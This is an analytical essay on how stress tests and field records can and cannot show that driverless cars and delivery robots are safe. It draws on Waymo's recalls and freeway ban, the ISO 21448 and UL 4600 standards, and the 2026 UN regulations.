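Waymo began installing the June update on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. According to its amended report to NHTSA, the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one.

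This repair is fairly broad and covers the car's perception, its priorities and the staff behind it. Waymo has not made public how it tested the repair. The amended report contains no test scenarios, number of runs or pass criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo tried the new software on closures that differed from those in Phoenix and the Bay Area. If Waymo mostly replayed the known incidents, it ran regression tests, and passing them would be little evidence of how the cars will handle the next closure.

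*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes Waymo's second recall report, which is the source for the autumn incidents. If there were no incidents between June 25 and October 1, the repair would have seemed to work for 14 weeks. Those weeks would have been poor evidence that it did, because the incidents come in clusters. Of the 24 incidents in the table, 18 happened on four days: five on April 19, seven on May 18, three on November 5 and three on November 9.

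Failures are likely to cluster when many vehicles running the same software encounter the same badly marked closure. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, so the relevant number here is how many different confusing closures the fleet has encountered. That number may be very small, and even a million miles on open freeway would not increase it.

### California's ban

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said the incidents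 came after the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the May failures.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt on Route 101. The company then also withdrew from freeways in its other markets but kept driving on city streets.

The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. It had no final remedy when Waymo announced it on November 20, so the interim measure, as in the flood recall, is to keep the cars away from the danger. Waymo filed another recall the same day, about police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions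 and then something briefly blocked the officer. Waymo had finished the repair for this recall on November 6.

Waymo must show the California DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to the state's freeways. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV has not published a pass mark. A useful one would count how many different closures the cars handle, including some that Waymo's engineers had never seen, and exclude the miles driven between them.

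### Hundreds of cars stalled at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic across the city (Yoshida, *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*). A stall that is only a nuisance when it happens to one car can delay ambulances and fire engines when it happens to hundreds.

Koopman, whom Yoshida interviewed, calls this a common-cause failure. Human drivers react to a dark traffic light in different ways, so they rarely all make the same mistake, but cars with the same software tend to react alike. He points out that even if 98% of 1,000 cars handled the situation correctly, the other 20 could cause a lot of trouble.

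The average also doesn't show whether cars get stuck all at once. If 1,000 drivers each had an independent 2% chance of getting stuck in a power cut, about 20 would typically get stuck, and almost never more than 40. If 1,000 identical cars shared a weakness that 2% of power cuts triggered, usually none would get stuck, but in one power cut out of 50 all of them would. The average is 20 in both cases, but a city could cope much more easily with about 20 stuck cars in each power cut than with 1,000 in one.

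Testing one car at a dark junction won't reveal problems that arise only when many cars need help at once. Suppose each car asks a remote assistant for one minute of help every two hours. A fleet of 1,000 then keeps about eight assistants busy. If all 1,000 cars ask within the same ten minutes, it takes 100 assistants to handle the requests in that time. Engineers can check for this by sending the help desk a large number of simulated requests at once, which is a stress test in the narrower, software-engineering sense.

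Koopman proposes going further and holding a full rehearsal in San Francisco with the emergency services. The FAA already requires airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years. Such drills can expose assumptions that nobody thought to simulate, such as a wrong hospital phone number. But they are expensive, and a drill for a power cut may not expose what would go wrong in an earthquake. Simulated loads should probably come first, because a company can run them every week.

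### The crash record

Waymo's strongest evidence of safety is its low rate of injury crashes. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter reports that Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

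Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on the human benchmark. If the benchmark includes roads or weather that Waymo's cars avoid, the comparison makes them look safer than they are. But with an 82% reduction, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high (1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6) for the cars to be no safer than people. It is much more likely that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they have mostly driven.

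The record shows less about deaths. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths in that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles they calculated it would need.

### How both can be true

Injury-crash counts leave out violations and other incidents that hurt no one. None of the school-bus violations in Waymo's first recall caused a collision, and Waymo says the same of the autumn freeway incidents. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. That counts as an injury crash if the child was hurt, however well the car reacted. Driving past a school bus while students are crossing counts only if the car hits one of them.

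An average over all driving also barely reflects a danger that is concentrated in a few situations. For example, suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and 0.1 of them involve stopped school buses. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes has 18. If that fleet then became ten times as dangerous as human drivers around stopped school buses, where children are getting off, it would have about one such crash and 19 in total, and its advantage would fall only from 82% to 81%.

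The crash record also combines many versions of the software. Cars running the version that led to the first school-bus recall drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025, at two million miles a week. That is about 7% of the total. The record ends in June 2026, before the autumn's freeway incidents. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles were probably on city streets, and the 82% is weaker evidence about freeways than about city streets. California's decision to close the freeways to Waymo and leave the city streets open fits this evidence well.

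Crash records leave out some harm. If stalled Waymo robotaxis block a junction and delay an ambulance, and the patient dies as a result, the death is not recorded as a Waymo crash.

The incident counts have a different weakness, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped school buses its cars have met and handled correctly. Hafezizadeh says that drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's 24 violations by mid-January were less than 1% of the total for that part of the school year. Waymo's cars did slightly better than the average driver if they made up 1% of the traffic that met a stopped bus, but they committed violations at about seven times the average rate if they made up 0.1%.

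## The argument from passed tests to safety

Waymo told NHTSA that its school-bus repair followed successful validation, yet its cars went on passing stopped buses. Whatever the tests were, passing them could show that the cars were safe around school buses only if several other things were also true. The delivery robot's makers face the same problem. To get from "the robot passed its tests" to "the robot is acceptably safe in use", they need five premises:

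1. The tests cover the conditions of use.
2. The oracle recognises every harmful outcome.
3. The system they tested is the system they deploy.
4. Behaviour in the tests carries over to use.
5. They ran enough tests.

If any of the five premises is false, the tests no longer show that the robot is safe, though it may still be. If the engineers are 90% confident in each premise and their doubts are independent, they can be only 59% confident that all five are true (0.9⁵). To guarantee 95% confidence in all five without assuming independence, they would need 99% confidence in each.

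### Do the tests cover the conditions of use?

Nobody can list everything that might happen on a pavement, and places differ too much for tests in one to replace tests in another. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, considers it unacceptable to approve a driverless vehicle for a route in Milton Keynes after testing it only in Greenwich and Coventry.

The best answer is to narrow the safety claim. If the robot's makers ask to use 40 named crossings, they can test at all 40. They still can't test every event that might occur there, so they also need a log of surprises from those crossings. If few of the logged events are the only ones of their kind, the makers have reason to expect, from the Good–Turing estimate, that new kinds will be uncommon.

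A coverage percentage is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose engineers describe each crossing by eight conditions, such as light, rain and traffic, with four levels each. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. A well-designed set of 32 tests can include every pair of levels, so the engineers could truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs. But those tests include less than 0.05% of the full combinations, and at most half of the combinations of levels for any three conditions, so they could easily omit a wet road at dusk with a swerving cyclist.

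### Would the oracle notice the harm?

A dangerous machine can pass a test if the pass criterion leaves out a hazard. If the only rule is not to touch cyclists, a robot would pass even if it blocked a dropped kerb and forced a wheelchair user into the road. A dangerous machine can also pass because the test is too easy. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the example of a car that can drive through a green light without changing its speed. A car that obeys traffic lights and one that ignores them would both pass. The paper calls this kind of error false acceptance and recommends tests that the car can pass only by visibly changing what it does.

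Engineers can add rules as they learn of new harms, and have people review a sample of the runs that passed. They can also test the oracle by hiding runs of staged bad behaviour among ordinary recordings. If it flags 45 of 50 staged runs, it probably catches between 78% and 97% of such behaviour. This test doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to stage. To learn about those, the company needs to collect and read complaints from pedestrians and reports from the emergency services.

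### Is it still the same system?

After a year in service, a robot has a scratched lens, newer software and different people answering its requests for help. A test of the robot alone would not reveal those people's mistakes. In Austin, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove past it after a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer. Suppose the delivery robot asks for help on one crossing in 200, and staff answer one request in 500 wrongly. That makes one wrong answer per 100,000 crossings, or one a day for a fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 100 crossings a day.

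Taken to its limit, this objection would mean that any change voids every earlier test. Engineers can reply that most changes don't affect the behaviour they tested, and that they can repeat the tests when a change might. This reply works well for a change to a few lines of ordinary code, but less well for a retrained neural network. D'Amour and colleagues found that 50 copies of one classifier, differing only in their random seeds, varied widely under stress.

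According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Netherlands proposed at a UN meeting in October 2026 to regulate AI in vehicles through the maker's organisational processes, so that updated models would not need re-approval. This would suit companies that update often, but its effectiveness would depend on those processes, which would have to include repeating the stress tests after each retraining. For the robot, good evidence would also include cold and spray tests on units that have already spent a year on the street, and drills for the remote staff.

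### Does the behaviour carry over?

Unless engineers test every situation, they have to infer from passed tests how a machine will behave in the others. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* identifies two assumptions that testers usually make without stating them. The first is that an autopilot is what the paper calls "rational", meaning that if it passes a hard test, it will also pass easier ones. The second is that it is "determinate", meaning that if it passes a manoeuvre from one starting state, it will also pass from every later state along the way. For example, an autopilot that spots a cyclist 20 metres away and stops correctly should also stop if the test begins halfway through that run. Most of the eight open autopilots tested in the paper did not satisfy these properties.

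Engineers can check both assumptions around the cases that matter most by restarting a passed run from its middle and by easing one condition at a time. They also have to check that simulated passes hold on the real machine, since the passes in the track and small-car studies often did but not always. If engineers repeat 59 randomly chosen simulated passes on a track and the robot passes every time, they can claim at 95% confidence that it would fail no more than about 5% of the simulated passes on the track. That rate may still be too high for tests in which failing means hitting a cyclist.

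### Were there enough tests?

Carmakers cannot drive enough test miles before release to establish how often a driverless car will cause deaths. The robot's makers can instead argue from its low kinetic energy. A 30-kilogram robot moving at 1.7 metres per second has about 43 joules, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 190,000, roughly 4,500 times as much. If a physical limiter keeps the robot from exceeding 1.7 metres per second, a few tests of the limiter are better evidence against fatal impacts than a very large number of crossings.

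A cyclist can fall while swerving around a stalled robot, and the robot can roll under a bus. For hazards like these, the makers need to count passed tests, and the count supports an estimate of the failure rate only if the tests were independent of one another and representative of use.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

Standards bodies have tried to make developers supply these premises. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a road-vehicle standard, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that cannot make out a pedestrian in haze. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. For the robot, a dry crossing at noon is known and safe. Salt spray on the lens with a street lamp ahead is known and unsafe until someone fixes the software. The other two areas contain safe and unsafe scenarios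 that nobody has thought of, so it is impossible to give examples of them.

Under this scheme, stress tests show whether a repair has made a known scenario safe, and they uncover unknown dangers. Developers must analyse the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and specify acceptance criteria for the risk that remains. The standard lets them decide how low that risk should be and how long to keep looking for unknown dangers. They can't settle either question by counting the scenarios in each area, because one common unsafe scenario can do more harm than 10,000 rare ones.

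UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. The maker has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each stress test has to support a particular claim in that argument, so a list of passed tests is not enough. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim to be false. If a robot's safety case assumes that it overlooks at most one cyclist in 10,000, and monitoring finds that it overlooks five in 10,000, the case needs revising even if nobody was hurt. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety. An independent assessor checks the case, and people still have to judge whether the argument is convincing and the risk acceptable.

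Manufacturers write their own safety cases and have a strong incentive to select favourable tests. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without meaningful independent evaluation. The risk is real in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A written safety case is still more useful than a phrase like "successful validation", because outsiders who can read it can identify which premise to challenge.

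### The UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations built around safety cases. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members, including the United States, each decide through their own process what to adopt.

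The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027, but Regulation 185 was still legally a draft in early December 2026. Under a July 30 notice from the United Nations (2026), the parties to the underlying agreement have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which discusses the January draft, the law firm Sidley calls it almost certain that the United States will not copy the global text into its own rules. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until at least July 31, 2027.

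The UN texts require several kinds of evidence. Auditors examine the maker's safety management system, which is how the maker finds and handles hazards throughout a vehicle's life. Authorities assess the safety case and may demand extra tests. The maker's own test results must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. After release, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

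Stress tests belong mainly to two of the three types of situation that the maker's scenarios must include: critical situations, which need prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and failure situations, which involve a fault such as a dead sensor. The third type is normal driving. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs, which also require the maker to explain how its scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD [operational design domain] and its boundaries" and to state its metrics and targets. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence. The paragraphs it quotes don't support a claim that strong, since they require road tests as well as simulation and track tests.

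The argument depends largely on what counts as "reasonable". According to Sidley, the draft says the system's driving shall not cause a collision, but sets no quantitative performance requirements. Consumer Reports points out that the benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", comes with no way to measure it. An average crash rate would be too lenient, because it includes crashes by drunk and exhausted drivers. The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the draft of those rules let manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, subject to approval, and argued that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety.

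The guidance for the UN rules offers some help with judging coverage and less with deciding how many scenarios to test. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes several proposals the European Commission made in April. One says that coverage can be judged by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, and that none of these is enough alone. Another encourages makers to justify how many scenarios they chose for testing the car's fallback response, but drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes. A third says authorities may run their confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Those tests could provide good out-of-sample evidence if the assessor avoids scenarios the maker has already practised.

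The rules give the least support to the premise that the deployed system is the one that was tested. Their first version leaves remote assistance for later. In October, the UK suggested that new requirements might cover what a vehicle does when expected remote help doesn't arrive, and Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems, whose behaviour can be hard to reproduce. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists both papers. The UK also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them. The motoring federation FIA seems right to call the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

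### Can critical scenarios support a guarantee?

None of these standards guarantees that a machine will never fail in a given situation. Some researchers think well-chosen critical scenarios could support such a guarantee, within stated limits, because one hard test can replace thousands of easy ones.

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1.7 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s². To stop, it needs

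1.7 × 0.3 + 1.7² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.5 metres

If a pedestrian steps out 1.2 metres ahead, no robot with these brakes could stop in time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls failing a robot for this a false rejection. A pedestrian at 1.6 metres is close to the hardest fair test. If the robot is rational, passing that test shows that it would also stop in time for a pedestrian at any greater distance. The paper develops this approach for four classes of basic driving scenario.

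The argument is valid, but its main premise is false for most of the autopilots the researchers tested. They conclude that strong enough guarantees are currently impossible, and recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. They also consider only nominal conditions, in which the vehicle has no faults, other road users obey the law and there are no temporary construction sites. Even a perfect guarantee for these conditions would not have covered the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered.

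Sifakis, a co-author of the paper, also writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he considers necessary in safety-critical systems. This is a very strict target for a car. The US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used comes to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 mph. If every failure were fatal, a car could be 20 times as safe as human drivers and still miss the target.

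Tests can still support a smaller guarantee when combined with other evidence. Engineers could add a separate emergency brake that stops the robot whenever a distance sensor detects something within 1.6 metres. This simple brake is much easier to make rational than a planner, so a few critical tests and an analysis of its code could support a strong claim about it. The tests and analysis would not show that the planner chooses a good moment to cross.

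Sifakis also argues that behaviour is not enough to judge whether an autonomous system is trustworthy, and that evaluators should examine how it uses its knowledge to decide. A robot's reasons matter to safety because they affect what it does in situations that were not tested. If it stopped for a cyclist because it recognised a particular red jacket, it may not stop for a cyclist wearing something else. Where engineers can look inside the system, doing so can strengthen the premise that its behaviour in tests will carry over to use.

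### Can only field experience show safety?

Others trust only a long record on real roads, and they have good reasons. Ordinary use has the right mix of conditions, real sensors and real remote staff, so nobody has to argue that a simulator or a test track resembles the street. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes over more than 270 million miles is better evidence about its injury rate than any set of staged scenarios could be.

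Consumer Reports supports safety cases and independent checks before release, as well as the use of field data. It wants companies to report the miles they drive along with their crashes, because a crash count alone isn't enough for an informed evaluation. The school-bus counts in Austin also lack mileage.

The position fails as a rule for deciding whether to release a machine, because somebody has to allow the first million miles before there is any record of them. A field record also still relies on at least some of the five premises. It describes older versions of the software in places where the fleet has already driven, and its oracle is often a list of reported crashes, which leaves out harm such as a delayed ambulance. But the position's supporters are probably right that only a field record can establish the rate of very rare outcomes such as deaths.

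### Release in stages, with the power to withdraw

A company can also start with a few machines, watch them closely and add more if they do well. If a defect injures someone once per 100,000 crossings and each robot makes 100 crossings a day, a fleet of 1,000 would injure about one person a day. That would be about 14 people if the company took two weeks to notice the pattern and withdraw the robots. With ten robots, the expected number over the same two weeks is 0.14.

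A first stage without injuries does not establish that a much larger fleet would be safe. Suppose ten robots make 100,000 crossings in 100 days and nobody is hurt. The rule of three gives an upper limit of three injuries per 100,000 crossings at 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 would make that many crossings in a day, so it could still injure three people a day. Growing tenfold at a time is safer than going straight to 1,000, but each new stage still carries some risk that the previous one could not rule out.

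Companies can learn faster from near misses than from crashes, because there are more of them. In October the European Commission reported on a test of two warning signs, using data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one was the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its score of 0.883 means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is useful, but crashes are so rare that most of its alarms would be false. The data also came from human drivers, and driverless vehicles may have different warning signs.

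A small deployment can't reveal failures that occur only in a large fleet, such as the stalling of hundreds of Waymo cars in San Francisco's power cut. The European Commission has proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Operators must also be able to withdraw machines quickly and safely. Waymo restricted its cars within hours of the San Antonio flood, but a robot that stops on command halfway across a road creates a new danger.

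Staged release is the most practical of the three approaches because it can use the other two. Critical scenarios can justify releasing the first ten robots, and the field record can justify releasing later ones. Staged release is fair to the people on the pavement only if the company sets stopping conditions in advance and someone outside the company can enforce them.

### A safety case for the delivery robot

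The UN rules would not apply to the knee-high robot. The expert groups behind them concluded that delivery robots might need their own vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The robot's makers could still write a safety case. University of York's *SACE*, a guide to safety cases for autonomous systems, begins with the operating context, so the main claim has to include it. The makers would claim that the robot is acceptably safe when it delivers groceries on the pavements and 40 named crossings of one city, between −10 and 40 °C, in any rain lighter than a downpour.

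Suppose that "acceptably safe" means no more than one injury in ten million crossings, and that the robot has passed all the tests below:

| Claim | Evidence | Do the stress tests support it? |
|---|---|---|
| It starts and drives at −10 °C | One new robot passed at −20 °C | Yes for that robot, but not yet for worn ones |
| It rejects impossible speeds | Injected values of 400, −5 and NaN, plus a review of the code | Yes |
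| It sees cyclists through a wet lens | Spray test with a dummy on a bicycle | Partly, for that spray, light and bicycle |
| It avoids swerving cyclists when a collision is avoidable | 100 withheld simulated swerves without a failure | Partly, if the simulator is accurate |
| It gets stuck on no more than one crossing in 1,000 | 3,000 representative crossings without getting stuck | No, the representative test does |
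| Remote staff give correct answers | None | No |
| It injures no more than one person in ten million crossings | None | No |

After 100 clean runs of the swerve test, the robot could still have a failure rate of about 3%. If a cyclist swerves like that on one crossing in 100,000, and every failure injures someone, the robot could cause three injuries in ten million crossings. The engineers would need 299 clean runs to bring the possible injury rate from swerves down to the target, and that would leave no allowance for any other hazard.

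Direct evidence for the last claim would require about 30 million crossings without an injury, which would take 1,000 robots 300 days and ten robots 82 years. Before any release, the company also has to drill its remote staff, repeat some of the simulated swerves on a track and test worn robots in the cold.

If those results are good, the company could justify a trial of ten robots, each with an attendant who can stop it, but not yet the use of 1,000 unattended robots. During the trial, the company should investigate every intervention and count it as a failure if the robot would otherwise have hurt someone, because the later robots will have no attendant.
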